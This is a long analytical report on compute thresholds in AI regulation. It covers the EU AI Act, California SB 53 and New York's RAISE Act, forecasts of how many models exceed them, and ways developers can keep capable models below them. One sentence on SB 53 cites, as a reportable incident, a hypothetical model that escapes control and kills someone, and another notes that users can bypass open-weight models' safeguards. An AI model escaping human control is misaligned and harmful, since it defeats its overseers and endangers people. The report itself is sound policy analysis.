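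The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but a company that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, so it has no auditor to check that estimate.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute themselves, and the research group Epoch AI has done so for hundreds of models. The estimate is fairly precise when the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, but many developers publish neither. For some models without these figures, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and uses that curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

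Epoch tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, hiding each figure and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25, which is too low but still above the European threshold. For Qwen-2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly presumed that the model had high-impact capabilities.

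Suppose this method puts a model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth below the European threshold. With an error of average size, the true figure would be either 3.6 × 10^24 or 1.8 × 10^25. If errors are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has roughly a 40% chance of being over the threshold. The estimate might justify asking the developer for its records, but it would be poor evidence that the developer had broken the law by not notifying.

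Even an honest figure from the developer leaves some doubt when it is close to the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24, the permitted error is too small to put the true figure over the threshold.

In 2025, Epoch AI listed 22 models that it thought were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it could not confidently rule out that they exceeded that level. It did not try to estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because these models use extra computation when answering questions, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

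## Which models a compute threshold catches and misses

Apart from those 22 uncertain cases, Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models whose training probably took at least 10^25 operations. The list still had 33 models in late November 2026, but the newest came out in mid-2025, so the true number is almost certainly higher. In separate data on model capabilities, Epoch AI gives estimates above the European threshold for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, three later models that are not on the list. Epoch AI has no training-compute figure for most models released in 2026.

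Epoch compiled the list by searching recent releases from companies with enough chips for such training, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Another 10 are "speculative", including those for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which Epoch placed above the threshold without giving a figure because of their abilities and OpenAI's resources. Six of the estimates are no higher than 1.2 × 10^25. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for one of these, Inflection-2.5, but raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, for which the developer had reported 10^25.

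Epoch's list also differs from the set of models the AI Act regulates. Some models on the list may be available only outside the European Union, and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch added it.

### How fast the number is growing

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data and a more cautious forecast of 3.4-fold growth, which gets three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.

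They then divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it, and models in the next factor of ten took about 9%. Earlier years followed a similar pattern, so they assume that it will continue. They also need the size of the largest model, which they draw at random, usually between 5% and 50% of the year's training computation. Their program adds models to each size group until it has used up the group's computation, and then counts how many exceed each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times and obtained these median totals:

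| Threshold | End of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

The European threshold would catch more new models each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch a steady 14 to 16 a year.

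Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. This is limited support for the method, because they chose its settings using data from the same years and some of the ranges were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54. They expect their medians to be too low, if anything, because the data covers only "notable" models.

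Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its projections on how much companies will spend on the largest training run. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the figure is 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection is 235 by 2030.

Developers now publish too little for anyone to check these forecasts properly, but those for 10^26 may be too high. Both methods assume that training runs will keep growing quickly, yet in September 2026 the largest known run was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at about five times a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July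 2026. A developer may have completed a run of that size without announcing it, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter article, notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute.

The forecast for 10^25 depends less on the largest runs, because that amount of computation is no longer expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, estimates that renting the chips for it cost about $7 million in 2024, assuming optimistic rental prices. The computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the threshold reaches ever smaller developers even if their models are no more dangerous than before.

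### Weak models above the threshold, strong ones below

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Selected models show how loosely that score now follows training compute:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | 147 |
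| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | No | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | Unknown | 158 |

The AI Act would presume that a model trained today with GPT-4's methods and compute had high-impact capabilities. Yet the model would score 20 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, which is under the compute threshold, and 32 points below GPT-5.5. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only 8 points apart.

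Such a model is probably a false alarm. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of thresholds, took it as known that models like GPT-4 could not design bioweapons. The developer would have a good case for rebutting the presumption, but would have to notify the European Commission and argue it. Overseeing the model would achieve little, since anyone who wanted to misuse a model of GPT-4's ability could download a better one.

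DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese companies, are among the better open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for people to download. Training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, yet their scores for general ability are too close to tell apart. Although these scores don't prove that Kimi K2.5 is dangerous, it is hard to see why a regulator should examine GPT-5 for dangerous abilities and ignore Kimi K2.5, which scores two points lower and which nobody can withdraw. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5, but the threshold gives it no reason to examine the model.

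The American states' threshold of 10^26 operations may miss GPT-5. If Epoch's compute estimate is right, GPT-5 falls below the threshold and is not a frontier model under California's law, although OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological risk as a precaution.

Too little is public to work out what share of the models that developers themselves class as dangerous exceed each threshold. For example, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk, but Epoch has no compute estimate for it. The available classifications would also overstate the share of dangerous models a threshold catches, because few developers of smaller models publish them.

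### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better training methods and prepare better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. A threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep catching that ability.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60. The highest is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them and fits a line to the decline in computation. It then averages the lines using subjective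 weights.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from changes in the price of reaching a given benchmark score. It uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. The estimate is based on the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. According to the newsletter, analysts have very little data. For each model they need a release date, a training-compute figure and a measure of ability that stays useful for years, but developers often withhold the compute figure, and models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks.

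*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small developers benefit less than these averages imply. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. In the study's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Epoch converts the results to an efficiency gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations. However, this figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, since the experiments went no higher than 10^18, and it leaves out most of the benefit of better data.

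| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Computation needed after two years for what took 10^25 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as converted by Epoch AI | 2 × 10^24 | 2.9 years |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

Even on the lowest estimate in the table, a threshold set in 2023 would now be ten times too high to catch the abilities it was meant to catch. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the computation. That is closer to the fast estimates, but one pair of models can't show which estimate is right, especially when they come from different companies and one compute figure is speculative.

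Part of the gain comes from distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one. Epoch's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of its training compute. Because the stronger model has to exist first, distillation explains how other developers catch up better than how anyone gets ahead.

Open-weight models are catching up quickly with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's capability score. For cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. The leading open-weight model in its tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks,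 and as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a successor to V3.2, also matched older closed systems, and that users can easily bypass such models' safeguards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was in the lead.

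Without compute figures for these newer models, nobody outside the companies can tell which of them exceed 10^25. *The Closing Window* points out that lowering the threshold would work only for a while. As the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, developers could train them on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

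### Biological models and image generators

Besides the models it misses because of drift, a compute threshold misses some specialised models that have never needed much computation, such as ESM3. ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can describe a function and get a candidate protein.

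Qureshi and colleagues compare these abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. Some sceptics doubt that help with a few steps adds much real-world risk, but Qureshi and colleagues reply that such help in effect reduces the number of steps. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps, the chance of completing them all is 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 75% for four of the steps, the overall chance rises fivefold, to about 4%. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured how much ESM3 helps with any step.

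The Act's text gives some support for covering ESM3. One recital associates generality with models that have at least a billion parameters and learn from large amounts of data, as ESM3 does. The criteria for designation also mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. However, the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, and they list a model of "physical systems" as an example that is not general-purpose.

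ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Only the smallest is free to download, and the others run behind an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues report 771 billion training tokens for the smallest version, which by the standard formula implies about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to it, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The downloadable model, which worries them most, would then fall below a thousandth of the European threshold. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations. A threshold low enough to catch the small ESM3 would cover far more than that.

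The lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in President Biden's executive order would probably have missed the small ESM3 too, and it made other errors in both directions. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much riskier than earlier models. The lower threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica-120B, which can work with biological sequences, because that model was trained mostly on other data. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, are unsure about them in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much computation as general-purpose models, the quality of their data matters more, and researchers have little evidence that their abilities grow predictably with compute.

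Image generators are even further below the threshold. Epoch found none above 10^25, and the well-known Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23. A generator that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent would normally fall below every general compute threshold in force. Transformer's defence of thresholds concedes that they suit this problem poorly. The harm depends on what the generator will depict, which has little to do with its size, so the European Union's 2026 ban applies at any level of compute.

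### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In 2024 Hooker predicted that fixed thresholds would miss dangerous models as small models improved. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a Llama model with 8 billion. These examples exaggerate the problem somewhat because they compare parameters, whereas the laws' thresholds are set in operations, and a small model trained on a lot of text can take more computation than a large one.

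Hooker's other arguments don't depend on that comparison. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as having the model reason step by step, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while adding little to the official compute count. Researchers also often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models. Instead of compute alone, Hooker would use an index of several measures that adjusts automatically.

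Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They say training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They object, however, that Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter. Transformer argues for such a filter because testing every new model for dangerous abilities would take thousands of evaluations, most of them on harmless models, and many startups couldn't afford it.

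Some of Hooker's criticism soon went out of date. When Hooker wrote, no released model exceeded 10^26 and only a handful exceeded 10^25, so the thresholds seemed to have little practical effect. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, and the European threshold now catches dozens of models.

The prediction about misses has held up well. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide only gradually, and thought improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. But Kimi K2.5 has matched Grok 4 on Epoch's score with about a ninetieth of the compute. The comparison is imperfect, since the models also differ in data and basic training methods, and developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks. Still, if a gap that large no longer shows up in the scores, compute is a poor way to rank models from different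 companies.

There is better evidence for Heim and Koessler's view of where new dangers first appear. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models from leading American developers. Their training compute is secret but very probably above 10^25 FLOP. Open-weight models took months to approach them, and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A compute threshold can therefore let regulators examine a new danger early, though perhaps only a few months before models that anyone can download pose it too.

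Even when used as a first filter, the threshold leaves the models below it unexamined, and Hooker predicted that the errors would be among those models. Heim and Koessler would rely on other laws for some dangerous low-compute models and would update the threshold as technology changes. They see reasons to lower it as training becomes more efficient, and to raise it as falling prices bring in more developers and some covered models turn out to be harmless.

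The drawback of lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP is that it would catch many more models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 4 models above 10^25 and 19 above 10^24. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt models like GPT-4, but probably GPT-5 as well. No single threshold can catch Kimi K2.5 without also catching GPT-4, because Kimi K2.5 was trained with less compute (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4).

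## How capable models can stay below a compute threshold

Besides using better training methods, a developer can make a model below a threshold rival one above it by starting from an existing model or by letting the finished model work longer on each answer. The official compute total may leave out much of that computation. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) analyse four such approaches: heavy fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, enlarging a smaller one, and using more computation on answers. Their estimates of the savings are only a rough guide because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

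### Heavy fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of specially chosen data. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and it mostly brings out abilities that the model already has. But a developer can also fine-tune on a large amount of general data, which amounts to continuing the original training. If a law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts each run separately, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tune it with another 8 × 10^25 without either run crossing the threshold.

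This route saves no computation, so it works only if the law doesn't require adding the runs together. President Biden's executive order didn't specify whether to add them. Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want regulators to track every small adjustment, since the Hugging Face site alone held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

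Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15% from the smallest improvement in loss that they take to reliably show new ability. They set this at 2%, because a model's measured loss varies randomly by about 1%. If loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute, a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. The result depends heavily on the exponent, and with the −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the increase is about 50%. A model's abilities can also change a lot while its average loss changes little. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

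### Reusing an existing model

Distillation is one form of reuse, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The teacher's training has already used the compute needed to find patterns in raw data, so the student can reach a given level of capability with less training. Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model begins by imitating a trained one and may go on to surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier model to speed up the training of its successor.

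Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models can cut training compute by up to about ten times. The best support comes from kickstarting, where a student model matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and from reincarnation, which saved a factor of 10 to 15 when matching the earlier model but only 2 to 5 when surpassing it. Neither result concerns large language models. Some of the language-model examples compare size instead of training compute. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. In the most direct comparison, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. A tenfold saving therefore looks favourable rather than typical. The estimate also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so only a developer that already has a teacher, or can use someone else's, gets the full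 saving.

Two possible remedies have been proposed. A law could cover the student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for models that learned from others. The first requires the student's developer to know how much computation was used to train the teacher, which many companies keep secret. Both require a definition of reuse, because so much text on the internet now comes from chatbots that almost any new language model has learned a little from older ones.

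### Enlarging a smaller model

A developer can also add untrained parameters to a finished model and train the larger model. The larger model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

The estimated compute saving is 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. The technique that saved 76% for an image-recognition model saved 60% for a small GPT model and 39% for BERT-Base. These models are tiny by current standards, and the savings may not carry over to models near a legal threshold. Even if they did, the effect would be modest compared with the other routes. A 76% saving would keep a model below the European threshold of 10^25 operations only if it would otherwise have needed less than about 4.2 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the European threshold to 5 × 10^24 for enlarged models, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest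 savings.

### Spending more computation on each answer

The fourth route needs no extra training. A trained model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. The second method works particularly well in mathematics and programming, where software can often check answers, so one correct attempt among many is enough.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer for a model of a given size lets a developer cut training compute about a hundredfold without losing performance. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount per answer can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as using five times the training compute.

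Later work supports the direction of this estimate better than its size. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the hundredfold figure without testing it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (not the 2024 paper of that name by Heim and Koessler), finds that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened, partly because of models that reason at length. It also says that its guidance rests on limited data, because DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had described its training in detail. In the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, agents also did better when they could process more tokens, but nobody has converted that improvement into an equivalent amount of training.

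Spending a thousand times as much computation on every answer makes a service expensive to offer to millions of people, so Pistillo and Villalobos think such a service may worry regulators less. Cost is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only a few good answers. *The Closing Window* notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, though very heavy use may still require a large data centre.

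One proposed remedy converts the extra computation a model uses per answer into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses a thousand times the normal amount per answer would then count as a 10^26 model. This is difficult to apply because computation per answer changes with each request, whereas training compute is fixed once training ends. Users often choose the amount per answer, and the developer of a downloadable model may never learn what they chose.

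### What current laws count

Since *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared, the European Commission has published its guidelines and three American states have passed laws. These guidelines and laws close some of the loopholes that let capable models stay below a compute threshold.

| Route | Estimated saving | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None | Counts the provider's own fine-tuning | Counts the developer's fine-tuning |
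| Reusing a model through distillation | Up to about 10 times | Counts private training text from the teacher, but not the teacher's training | No rule on distillation |
| Enlarging a model | 20% to 76% | Counts both stages, without adjusting for the saving | Probably counts both stages |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times | Doesn't count it | Doesn't count it |

A developer can therefore no longer stay below the threshold by splitting one large training run in two, but can still use the methods estimated to save the most compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the European threshold may miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative" computation "used for training" quite broadly. However, the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason at length does count as training.

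When one company modifies another's model, regulators also have to decide who is responsible. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative figure because larger models need more compute to train on the same amount of extra data. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original total instead uses a third of the legal threshold for the original model's class, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for systemic-risk models and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. The new provider needs to document only its own changes, but if the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

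The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider, as Orrick notes, and this leaves a gap. Suppose another company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total crosses the European threshold, but the second company has used only 22% of the original compute and normally doesn't become a provider, so neither company clearly has to notify the Commission. This can happen with any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

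For very large models, a third of the original training compute is a lot. Another company could use 1.6 × 10^26 operations, 16 times the European threshold, to modify a model the size of Grok 4 and still be below a third. The European Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. That seems to imply that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful when the modifier is a stranger who downloaded the model.

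The one-third threshold is only an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat a company below the threshold as a provider. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at changes in behaviour instead. Their approach could catch modifications that use little compute but have large effects, but it would bring back the testing problems that made compute attractive as a trigger.

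For now, few companies modify models on this scale. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported during the 2025 consultation that the AI Office assumed no existing modification had reached a third of 10^25 operations.

New York's original RAISE Act addressed distillation directly. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The clause resembled the first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for reuse, with a minimum cost added. The legislature deleted it in the amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect, so it was never tested in practice.

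The deleted clause would not have covered a small laboratory that distilled a large company's model. The original law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### One model under two laws

Suppose Company A trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters. The European Union presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but in California it isn't a frontier model. Several things could happen next:

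| Next step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning | Same model and same duties | The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so A is a frontier developer |
| Company B adds 2 × 10^25 instead | 22% of the original, so B normally isn't a provider | Depends on whether A's training counts |
| B adds 4 × 10^25 instead | 44% of the original, so B is a provider and must notify | Depends on whether A's training counts |
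| B distils A's model into a smaller one, using 8 × 10^24 in all | Below the threshold | Not a frontier model |
| A user spends 1,000 times the normal computation on each answer | No change | No change |

In the second case, B uses twice the computation that would bring a new model into the European Union's systemic-risk class, yet takes on none of a provider's duties. California's statute doesn't make clear whether another company's original run counts toward B's total. If it does, B's 2 × 10^25 operations make B a frontier developer. If it doesn't, B would need to use more than 10^26 operations of its own to become one.

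One proposed remedy, a rule based on the teacher model, would cover the distilled model in the European Union, where A's original model exceeds the threshold. It would cover the distilled model in California only if A had already done the extra fine-tuning. Another remedy, lowering the thresholds tenfold to 10^24 in the European Union and 10^25 in California, would cover the distilled model only in the European Union.

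Whether New York's old clause covered B's model would have depended on when B trained it, assuming that A's model had reached 1.1 × 10^26 operations and that B was large enough for the law to apply. At the optimistic 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, B's model would have cost about $5.6 million, just above the $5 million minimum. If prices halve every two years, the same training would cost about $2.8 million in 2026, and the clause would not cover it.

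### Models that stay inside the company

Under the AI Act, a company becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that a company uses only for its own research appears not to count as placed on the market.

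Pistillo and Villalobos describe distillation from an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer never releases but uses to train a smaller "student" model for sale. The Commission's guidelines don't specify whether training a student is an essential internal process. One could argue that it is, because the student wouldn't exist without the teacher, or that it isn't, because the teacher is used only before the student is sold. If the second view is right, the teacher isn't on the market, the student is below the threshold, and neither is in the systemic-risk class.

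California's law would cover the teacher model's developer, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The student model still wouldn't be a frontier model, so releasing it wouldn't trigger the duties that apply to releasing one.

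Either approach depends on regulators learning that the teacher exists. Erben and colleagues treat finding undeclared training runs as a separate task from checking declared ones, and discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might also divide one training run among several smaller data centres. This doesn't reduce the training compute that current laws count, because their thresholds apply to a model's total wherever the computation takes place. Dividing the work among several organisations doesn't clearly help either, because the European Commission usually regards the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of a model developed for it. A developer that crosses the threshold with a divided run and doesn't report it has broken the law, so the problem is detecting the violation.

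Distributed training would be a more serious weakness in a law that monitors data centres by size. *The Closing Window* considers an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute and require monitoring of every cluster above a certain size. If developers could train dangerous models across many clusters below that size, monitors might see none of the work. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled operator might disguise these.

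### Does motive matter?

Developers have good commercial reasons to use all these methods. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and enlarging an old model saves part of the cost of training a new one. Many of the methods are also older than the laws. Researchers published kickstarting in 2018 and TinyBERT in 2019, years before President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold.

The fact that a model falls just below a threshold is weak evidence that its developer tried to stay under the limit. GPT-5, for example, is probably below California's current threshold. But when OpenAI released it in August 2025, Biden's order was no longer in force and Governor Newsom had not yet signed California's law.

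Pistillo and Villalobos give no example of a developer that used one of their four routes to escape a legal duty, and neither does Maldonado, who wrote after all three states had passed their laws. This doesn't show that avoidance is rare, because developers publish little about how they plan their training. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* also reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which could settle a dispute about what to count without the public hearing of it.

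Internal planning documents would be better evidence that a developer avoided the threshold deliberately, as would a design that makes little commercial sense without the threshold. For example, a developer might choose a model that needs a great deal of computation for every answer when a larger training run would have been cheaper overall. Researchers can also test for an unusual number of models just below the threshold, but they need reliable compute figures.

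A dangerous distilled model poses the same risk to the public whether its developer used distillation to save money or to avoid an audit. A rule that counted the compute used to train the teacher model would apply in both cases, but a rule against deliberate avoidance would apply only in the second, and only if a regulator could prove intent.

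## Company size as a trigger: revenue, research spending and users

A compute threshold applies to models, but some laws also set criteria for the company that makes them. California and New York use revenue as well as compute to separate large developers from small ones, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. The European Union's law on online platforms has a trigger based on the number of users.

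### California's two steps

Under SB 53, a company that crosses the compute threshold becomes a frontier developer and has some basic duties, but only a "large frontier developer" has all the duties. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the law, a developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the people or companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under the same control.

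| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
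| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The lack of fines weakens the basic duties. A developer below the revenue threshold must report an incident in which its model escapes control and kills someone, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report it. Other laws may still apply, and safety staff can sue over retaliation whatever the company's revenue. Even for a company just above the threshold, the maximum fine is only 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

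The revenue threshold came from negotiations over the burden on companies. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with the removal of a requirement for independent audits.

The law also uses compute and revenue to measure different things. In its yearly review, the California Department of Technology must recommend definitions under which "frontier developer", which depends on compute, covers companies at the frontier of AI, and "large frontier developer", which adds a revenue test, covers "well-resourced" ones. The department stopped taking public comments for the first review on June 1, 2026.

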